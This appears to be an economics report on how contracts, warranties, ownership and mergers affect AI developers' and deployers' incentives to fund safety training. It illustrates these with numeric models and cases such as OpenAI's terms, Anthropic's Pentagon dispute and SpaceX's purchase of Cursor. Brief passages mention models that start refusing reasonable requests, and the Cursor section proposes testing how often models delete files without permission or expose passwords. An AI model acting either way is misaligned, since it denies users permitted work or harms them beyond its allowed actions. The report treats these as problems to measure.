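Suppose blank pens sell for 40, printing costs 10, and the printed pens are worth 58 to the customer but only 25 to anyone else. The customer promises to pay 50. Once the seller has printed the pens, the customer could offer 25 instead and save 25. If it does, the seller never prints for it again, and the customer gives up a gain of 8 a year. If a dollar next year is worth 70 cents today, those lost gains are worth about 19 today, less than the 25 saved, so the customer breaks its promise.

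A signed contract for 40 helps, because the customer can then withhold only the remaining 10. The customer would lose 19 by withholding that 10, so it pays.

Itoh and Morita's solution helps only if the investment makes the product worth less to other buyers. A developer that adapts its model for one agency can keep a copy of the original, so the adaptation doesn't reduce what others would pay for that original. General safety training usually makes a model more attractive to other customers. The solution would fit cases in which the developer gives up something scarce, such as engineers or computing capacity it could have used for another client.

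### Longer contracts for coal

Firms in other industries seem to use long-term contracts to protect against hold-up. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and US electric utilities. The two sides signed longer-term contracts and relied less on repeated bargaining where investments specific to the relationship mattered more, as when a utility builds a power station beside a mine.

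The causation could run the other way, since a long contract makes specific investments safer for a firm. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this by comparing coal purchases before and after a 1990 change in US air-pollution law, and found broad support for the theory. However, *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that the average length of coal contracts fell from around 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s.

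These studies show how firms write contracts, not whether the contracts lead to the right amount of investment. Coal is also easier to contract for than safe behaviour. A laboratory can measure coal's heat and sulphur content, and a fixed price works because a mine that installs better machinery lowers its own costs.

Contracts for AI models are much shorter, and customers who pay published prices may have no price guarantee beyond a couple of weeks. By Joskow's reasoning, this could mean that neither side makes large investments specific to the other. But models also become outdated so quickly that a ten-year price for one would make little sense, even for a deployer that had built its whole business around it.

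### What OpenAI promises its customers

In the May 2025 version of its standard business agreement, OpenAI's only general warranty about quality is that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it provides them "as is", with no guarantee that answers will be accurate or that it will correct defects. Customers alone are responsible for judging whether the output suits their purpose.

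OpenAI also disclaims the implied warranties that US law would otherwise add, such as fitness for a particular use. Stremitzer's argument relies partly on courts supplying a minimum quality when a contract doesn't mention one, and he notes that earlier, more pessimistic findings still apply if firms remove these warranties without replacing them. OpenAI's documentation warranty could, in principle, replace them. If the documentation stated a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named test, a model that exceeded it would presumably breach the warranty.

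OpenAI's agreement leaves most accident costs with the customer who deploys the model. Neither side normally owes the other for lost profits or other indirect losses, and each side's total liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. That cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or to each side's promises to pay for certain lawsuits against the other. For example, the customer has to pay OpenAI's costs when someone sues over the customer's own application.

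Suppose a travel agency pays OpenAI $20,000 a year, and the agency's chatbot gives a traveller advice that leads to a $300,000 claim. If the traveller sues the agency, the agency can normally recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI, and only if OpenAI broke the agreement. If the traveller sues OpenAI instead, the agency may have to pay the whole $300,000. These clauses decide only which firm bears the loss.

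Shifting losses to deployers doesn't necessarily reduce safety training, because deployers will pay more for a safer model. But the developer must then rely on later fees for its reward.

OpenAI limits its responsibility further for newer and riskier uses. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Users of its personal agents, which can spend money on their behalf, are responsible for supervising the agents and for what they do. Clinics and banks might value safety training most in these areas, but OpenAI's standard terms don't promise them any particular level of it.

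### Minimum payments and changes

Some customers commit to a minimum payment, which they generally can't cancel. The developer can count on this money and could use it to fund safety training in advance, but the customer owes the same amount however much safety training the developer does.

A commitment signed before training is therefore much like the fixed price discussed above, which weakened the developer's incentive. Tsoy's subscription avoids this problem because the firms agree on it after training. Real contracts probably combine the two effects, because a customer disappointed with this year's model can commit to less next year.

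OpenAI keeps wide discretion over the service. It can update its models, and changes to its published prices take effect after 14 days. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide to leave and must then give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, found in its *OpenAI Business Terms* that this exit right was still in place in August 2026.

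The right to leave protects capability better than it protects safety. A customer could argue that a model does less than before if it has started refusing reasonable requests, but would find this harder to argue if the model has started answering requests it should refuse.

Data security gets much stronger protection. OpenAI promises to follow specified security measures, gives customers an independent auditor's report on request, and lets them leave if it materially weakens those measures. If it breaches them, it can also owe compensation for indirect losses, up to the general cap. These terms don't cover how well the chatbot behaves, but they show that OpenAI will make binding promises about a quality that customers can't easily observe. Auditors have established ways to check security controls, and a comparable standard for model behaviour might make similar promises possible.

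OpenAI also forbids customers to bypass safety measures or break its usage policies, and it can suspend those who do. These rules help the benefits of OpenAI's safety training reach the people who use the product, and they protect OpenAI's reputation, but they don't fund any training.

Large customers may negotiate different terms in private, as Cursor's change-of-control clause suggests. A bank, for example, could already have a safety threshold in its contract without outsiders knowing.

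### Why copyright gets better cover

OpenAI accepts the cost of one kind of bad output. If someone claims that a business customer's use of a model's answers infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, OpenAI covers the customer's liability and legal costs, with no cap. This gives OpenAI its own financial reason to train its models not to reproduce protected work, so deployers are no longer the only ones who benefit from that training.

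The cover lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety features, which gives deployers a reason to keep them on. It also excludes answers that the customer has modified or combined with other companies' products, so an agency that connects its chatbot to another company's booking software would have to check whether it was still covered.

Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party* reports that by the end of 2023 Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, IBM, Adobe and Shutterstock were all offering some protection against intellectual-property claims. Developers will evidently take on a liability when enough business customers worry about it and rival developers are offering to do the same.

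Bad advice is harder to insure against in this way. The risk of copying comes largely from the training data, which the developer chose, while the advice a chatbot gives about cancellations also depends on the agency's instructions and records. A developer might still cover a narrower set of failures, such as when a model on its default settings explains how to make a weapon. The agency has little influence over these failures, and the developer can test for them before release.

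### Open weights and no access fee

Open-weight models often come with permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use and modify the models for free and offer no warranty. Deployers can take the safety training without paying for it, so there is no fee to negotiate and no hold-up in the strict sense.

The developer may still earn something from its own products. Suppose they account for 30% of the value in the earlier illustration, and the developer keeps that value but gets nothing from anyone else. It then spends 9 on safety, compared with 25 when it bargains with a deployer and 100 at the jointly best level.

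A developer that releases its model's weights wouldn't earn much extra by selling access to its own hosted version, because it would have to compete with other companies' low prices for hosting the same weights. A developer with a cloud business could earn more, since it makes money on computing whenever a safer model attracts more use.

Reputation may matter more for open models than for hosted ones. A developer can correct a hosted model after problems appear, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it has a stronger reason to find problems in an open model before release. It will probably also adopt cheap measures, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, regardless of its return.

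Some licences add conditions. Meta's Llama 3 licence banned a list of harmful uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The bans don't increase Meta's return on safety training, and Meta can't see most of what people do with the weights. The size limit allows Meta to charge a few very large companies but not the thousands of smaller ones that benefit. A lower limit would raise more money, but some deployers would switch to a model with a fully permissive licence.

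Open weights protect deployers from hold-up, because a travel agency that has downloaded a model under a permissive licence needn't fear a higher access fee. In the earlier example, ten agencies that feared later fees aimed for a safety level of only about 4.2. With open weights they would aim for 6 again, even if the developer did no training beyond the baseline, but each would have to buy 5 points of data. Together they would spend 50, compared with 40.25 in total when a developer did part of the training.

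An agency without the skill or data to train a model wouldn't reach 6. Open licences therefore suit deployers that can do their own safety work, while those that use a model unmodified depend on whatever safety work the developer chose to include.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department may be the clearest public example of a developer and a customer disagreeing over safety terms after signing a contract. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and then failed to agree on how the department could deploy Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

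In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The government relied on two separate legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

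On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The timing fits a customer reopening safety terms after integrating a model, but it's unclear from the news reports who was trying to change the deal. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it refused military and security work, even though the department believed the contract allowed that work. If the department was right, Anthropic was trying to restrict uses it had already sold, but if the original contract included Anthropic's limits, the department was trying to remove them. The contract may also have been incomplete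 and left the matter unclear.

In either case, this differs from the hold-up in Tsoy's model, where deployers want safety and try to pay less for it. The department wanted fewer restrictions, and price doesn't seem to have been the issue. Unlike a travel agency, it could also go beyond refusing to buy and stop other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic could afford to refuse the department's terms. The whole contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's roughly $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, although losing contractors' business could cost the company more. A developer that depended on the department for half its sales might have accepted the terms.

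The fear Katsas describes is closer to Xie's view that deployers are the ones at risk. The department worried that Anthropic would use its control over the model to decide a question their negotiations had left unresolved. A travel agency takes a similar risk when it signs OpenAI's standard agreement, because OpenAI can update its models during the contract. If the agency dislikes the result, it can complain or look for another supplier.

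## Would common ownership raise safety investment?

If a contract can't specify how a developer trains or changes its model, the developer and the deployer can merge so that one owner decides. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that the danger of hold-up pushes firms towards common ownership, although economists dispute whether hold-up explains General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body. Grossman, Hart and Moore showed that ownership strengthens the owner's incentive to invest but weakens the other side's, so a merger can raise safety spending in one part of the supply chain and lower it in another.

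### What an owner controls

An owner has residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner of a model's weights can retrain the model, loosen its refusals or withdraw it from sale, unless the owner has promised not to.

Ownership matters most if a developer and its customer fall out. Safety training changes the weights, so whoever owns the weights keeps the results. A developer that owns them can sell the same training to other customers. If the customer, such as a travel agency, owned them, the developer would leave with little more than its methods and the skills of its staff.

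What each side could earn alone affects what it gets in bargaining, even if the two never separate. A merger doesn't end that bargaining, because the people on both sides are still there. When a developer buys a travel agency, the people who test the agency's chatbot become the developer's employees, and they have to persuade it to reward that work.

### Who should own the model and the chatbot

Suppose a developer and a deployer both do safety work, and each adds 20√s to their joint value by spending s. If one of them owns both the model and the chatbot, the owner could realise 80% of the value of its own work without the other side, and the other side could realise 20% of the value of its work alone. If each owns its own part, each could realise 50%. A side that could realise a fraction λ of its work's value alone gets a share (1 + λ)/2 of that value, and spends 100 times the square of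 that share.

As separate firms, each side gets 75% of the value it adds and spends 56.25, for a joint net gain of 187.5. If either side owns both firms, the owner gets 90% and spends 81, while the other side gets 60% and spends 36. Total spending rises from 112.5 to 117, but the safety work is still worth 300, because the owner's extra spending adds less value per unit than the other side's lost spending did. The joint net gain therefore falls to 183.

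Now suppose the developer's work is worth 40√s, perhaps because the deployer uses the model almost unmodified.

| Value of the developer's work | Who owns the model and chatbot | Developer spends | Deployer spends | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20√s | Each owns its own part | 56.25 | 56.25 | 187.5 |
| 20√s | Developer | 81 | 36 | 183 |
| 20√s | Deployer | 36 | 81 | 183 |
| 40√s | Each owns its own part | 225 | 56.25 | 468.75 |
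| 40√s | Developer | 324 | 36 | 480 |
| 40√s | Deployer | 144 | 81 | 435 |

The party whose safety work matters most should own the assets. In this example, developer ownership is better than separation only if the developer's work is worth at least 36% more than the deployer's for the same spending. Developer ownership is probably better for a simple customer-service chatbot, but the deployer would be the better owner for a hospital product whose safety depends mostly on clinical testing.

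The result also depends on how useful the model and the chatbot are without each other. Suppose neither were much use alone, so that separate firms could each realise only 20% without the other. Their joint net gain would fall to 168, and any single owner would do better. This is why Hart and Moore recommend common ownership for assets that are useless apart. This argument for merging is fairly weak in AI, because most chatbots can run on another model and most models have other customers.

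Ownership might also matter less than these numbers suggest if the two sides bargain as Inderst and Wey describe. When each side's work is worth 20√s, an owner could leave with 80% of the value of its own work, but it gets more by staying and taking half the combined value. Its threat to leave therefore isn't credible, and each side spends 25 whoever owns the assets.

### Savings that make a model less safe

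Owners also have an incentive to cut costs, sometimes at the expense of quality. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares public services run by government employees with those run by private contractors. A contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without asking permission and keep the savings. Its incentive to do so is typically too strong, because it ignores the damage to any aspect of quality that the contract doesn't specify. The paper's main application is private prisons, where a contractor can save money on guards in ways that lead to more violence.

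A developer could similarly save money by having fewer people check its training data. Suppose that spending x on finding such savings cuts its costs by 20√x but costs a travel agency 15√x in extra accidents that no agreed test would reveal. The two together gain most when x = 6.25. A developer that owns the model and has already fixed its fee chooses x = 100. It saves 200 and the agency loses 150, so after the 100 spent finding the savings, the two together are 50 worse off than if the developer had spent nothing.

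If the agency owned the model, the developer would need its approval for each change. They would share the net benefit, so the developer would spend only about 1.6 on looking for savings. That is too little, but it still produces a joint gain of 4.7 out of a possible 6.25. If the developer instead bought the agency and received its profits, it would bear the cost of the accidents itself, so it would have a reason to stop spending near 6.25.

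Safety is partly a quality of this kind, because no contract covers every request a model might receive. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny accept that competition can also limit harmful cost-cutting, and a travel agency can change models far more easily than a government can move its prisoners. Their comparison is less helpful for harm to outsiders, because the alternative owner in their paper is a government, which is supposed to care about everyone affected. A travel agency has little more reason than a developer to care about outsiders.

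### Buying one customer or all of them

Tsoy works out which safety levels would maximise the whole industry's profit, but doesn't model mergers. A company that owned the developer and every deployer would presumably aim for those levels. In the earlier example with ten travel agencies, this would roughly double the developer's training but make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies would no longer use safety to compete for customers.

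Buying a single agency would have a much smaller effect. The developer would keep all of the savings from its training at that agency and half of the savings at the other nine. It would train to about 7.6 points instead of 6.25, and all ten agencies would buy slightly less data of their own, leaving their chatbots at a safety level of 6. So a merger can reduce the developer's underinvestment without making any product safer.

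Developers that sell their own chatbots and coding tools are already in a similar position, but those products may also compete with their customers'.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Most of the large deals between AI companies fall well short of common ownership. Microsoft said it held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. That stake gives Microsoft a share of OpenAI's profits but not control of the company, so the two still have to bargain.

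Microsoft and OpenAI's contract has become much less exclusive. In January 2025, OpenAI offered its API only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products (Microsoft, 2025). In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought this exclusivity gave Microsoft enough leverage to "strangle" OpenAI while it developed competing models (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024).

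OpenAI instead found other partners. In February 2026 it made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, but they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. The rate is 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in return for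 giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells.

The 20% revenue share could weaken OpenAI's incentive to do safety training. In the illustration with one deployer, a developer that gets half the value spends 25, but spends 16 if it has to pass on a fifth of its revenue. The cap may remove this effect. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap whatever it does, an extra dollar of revenue doesn't increase the total it pays, and spending in the illustration returns to 25.

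The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI could matter more. If a safer model helps Microsoft resell more OpenAI products, the published terms give OpenAI no share of the extra revenue. If a quarter of the value in the illustration reached customers through Microsoft, and the developer earned half of the rest without paying a revenue share, the developer would spend about 14. OpenAI could still gain indirectly, for example if Microsoft's customers later bought from OpenAI itself, and the companies may have private terms that reward quality.

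OpenAI and Microsoft now have better alternatives to working with each other. OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's rivals, and Microsoft is building its own frontier models (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, 2026). In the property-rights model, this strengthens both companies' incentives to invest. But the two still depend heavily on each other. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026), and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

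### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4% when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of those shares carry voting rights. Amazon also has convertible notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can't convert them while it holds more than 12%.

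According to Anthropic's October filing, its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through one special share. The trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Amazon and Google can't use their shares to order either more or less safety training.

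A non-voting stake can still affect investment, because a deployer that owns part of its supplier gets back some of what it pays and so has less reason to bargain hard. If the deployer in the illustration owned 14.6% of the developer, equal bargaining power would give the developer about 59% of the value instead of 50%, and the developer would spend 34 instead of 25. A real deployer would need a large stake to make much difference, and few travel agencies could afford one.

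Amazon and Google also resell Claude to other businesses, which still bargain in their own interest. Customers who bought this way supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg. The cloud companies keep a fee, and they can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms. If they use that knowledge to bargain or improve competing models, Anthropic could lose part of the return on its work.

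Amazon and Google also have power over Anthropic because they supply it with chips and money. Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy from them, even if it doesn't use all of it. In its final prospectus, Anthropic warns that cloud companies may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published contract, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue targets reward safety training that customers will pay for, but they could discourage work that delays a release or prevents harm customers never see, especially if Anthropic were close to missing a target.

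### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor is a case of common ownership. SpaceX now controls both the Grok models and the code editor, so Grok's trainers can expect SpaceX to keep more of the benefit when they make the model work better in Cursor. Cursor's staff now have less control. If they spend months on guardrails for another company's model, SpaceX can stop offering that model.

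*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) analyses a similar trade-off. In its model, a merger removes the fee the deployer pays the developer, so the deployer does more to adapt the model to its users. In doing so, the deployer also learns how the model behaves, which makes later adaptation cheaper. But the merged company commits itself to its own model, even if a rival later offers one that is easier to adapt. The merger raises the companies' joint profit and benefits consumers if this learning effect is strong enough, but can harm both the companies and consumers if it is weak.

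The purchase put Cursor's choice of models at risk. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI had given notice to end its contract, and OpenAI did not reach a new agreement with SpaceX until December. Xu and colleagues also find that a partial merger changes the comparison, because the deployer can still use a rival's model. They hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their analysis applies better to a deployer's guardrails than to a developer's safety training.

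There seems to be no published evidence on whether safety work changes after a merger like this. The reports on Cursor cover its models, prices and access to suppliers. Comparing Cursor before and after the merger wouldn't isolate the effect of common ownership, because SpaceX also changed the models Cursor offers. A better test would be to run the same Grok model in Cursor and in an independent editor, and measure how often each deletes files without permission or exposes passwords. Researchers would also need results from before the merger, since Cursor's guardrails may already have been better or worse than its rivals'.

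### Shutting out rivals

A developer with its own products may gain by giving competing deployers worse service. In *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026), the developer can slow down their responses, limit how much text they can process, or withhold features. This moves some of the deployers' customers to the developer's product but drives away some API business. For example, if the developer gains $5 of profit from those customers and loses $3 in access fees, it has a reason to discriminate. This incentive grows with the profit margin on its own product and shrinks when API prices are higher or deployers can leave easily.

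Poor service also reduces the return on a deployer's own efforts, so the deployer invests less. Besanson's model covers quality in general, but the same reasoning applies to safety tests. A coding company has less to gain from testing its product thoroughly if it expects to lose customers because its supplier keeps slowing it down.

Besanson compares four companies and finds that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to discriminate. Anthropic's risk is higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on its API. These comparisons rest partly on judgement. The model also has only one supplier, and deployers that can send requests to several are better protected.

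Developers can also withhold their most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Caution is a good reason to restrict a dangerous model, but restrictions can also give the developer and its partners an advantage over everyone else. Outsiders will struggle to tell which motive matters more. Requiring equal access would prevent favouritism but could make a careful release harder. Besanson proposes more transparency about who gets access, which would interfere less with careful releases.

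Korinek and Vipra argue that vertical integration can relieve hold-up, improve quality control and lower prices because only one company adds a markup. They worry that integration by powerful technology companies could also shut out rivals and reduce the number of independent firms trying new ideas. Rising training costs might leave room for only a few developers, and a lab with better internal models could use them to get further ahead.

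It's unclear whether a more concentrated market would be safer. Developers with fewer rivals might feel less pressure to rush out new models, but a bank that finds a model unsafe would have fewer alternatives. Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to have stronger powers to block harmful acquisitions beforehand, because a buyer can transfer important technology before anyone undoes the merger.

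### Fewer chances to slow down

A supply chain with separate companies gives more people a chance to slow AI development if it becomes dangerous. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical supply chain in which five companies each control one stage, from chips to fine-tuning. Any of them could make further progress harder for the others, though probably not stop it. If one company owned all five stages, whether development slowed would depend on how cautious that company was.

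Suppose a supply chain has five stages with one company at each, and each company independently has a 30% chance of being cautious enough to slow down. The chance that at least one does so is 83%, compared with 30% if a single company owned all five stages. With three competitors at each stage, all three would have to slow down, or customers would switch to one that hadn't. The chance of all three slowing down at one or more of the five stages is 13%. If three companies each owned a full supply chain, the chance that all three would slow down is about 3%.

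Separation therefore helps in both cases, but competition removes much of the benefit. It is also generous to assume that the companies are independent, since they share investors, read the same research and face the same government. A company at a bottleneck could also hold up development to get a higher price while claiming to be cautious.

For everyday failures, this argument matters less than who pays for training, but it matters more for catastrophic risks. A merger that modestly improves a travel chatbot could do more harm than good if it also removes one of the few companies able to refuse to supply a dangerous project.

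### Harm that no owner pays for

Common ownership doesn't give a company a reason to prevent harm to people outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people using AI systems to create intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, and neither the developer nor the app company bears any of it. A merged company wouldn't either, unless the law held it liable or its reputation suffered.

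A merger could make the law easier to apply because a victim would have one company to sue, and that company couldn't blame a separate supplier for the failure. But the deployer would no longer be an independent customer that could test the model, complain about it in public and switch to another supplier.

In the earlier example, spending s on safety is worth 20√s to the two firms combined and prevents 10√s of harm to outsiders. A single owner that pays nothing for the harm spends 100, although 225 would be best for everyone. If the firms stay separate and the developer is liable for all the harm, they bargain over the combined benefit of 30√s, and the developer spends about 56. A merged company that is also liable spends 225.

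In that example, a merger raises safety spending more than liability does, but liability does more when outsiders have more to lose. If the same spending prevented 40√s of harm to outsiders, the merged company would still spend 100 without liability, while a separate developer that was liable would spend 225. Reaching the best amount, which would then be 900, would take both a merger and liability.
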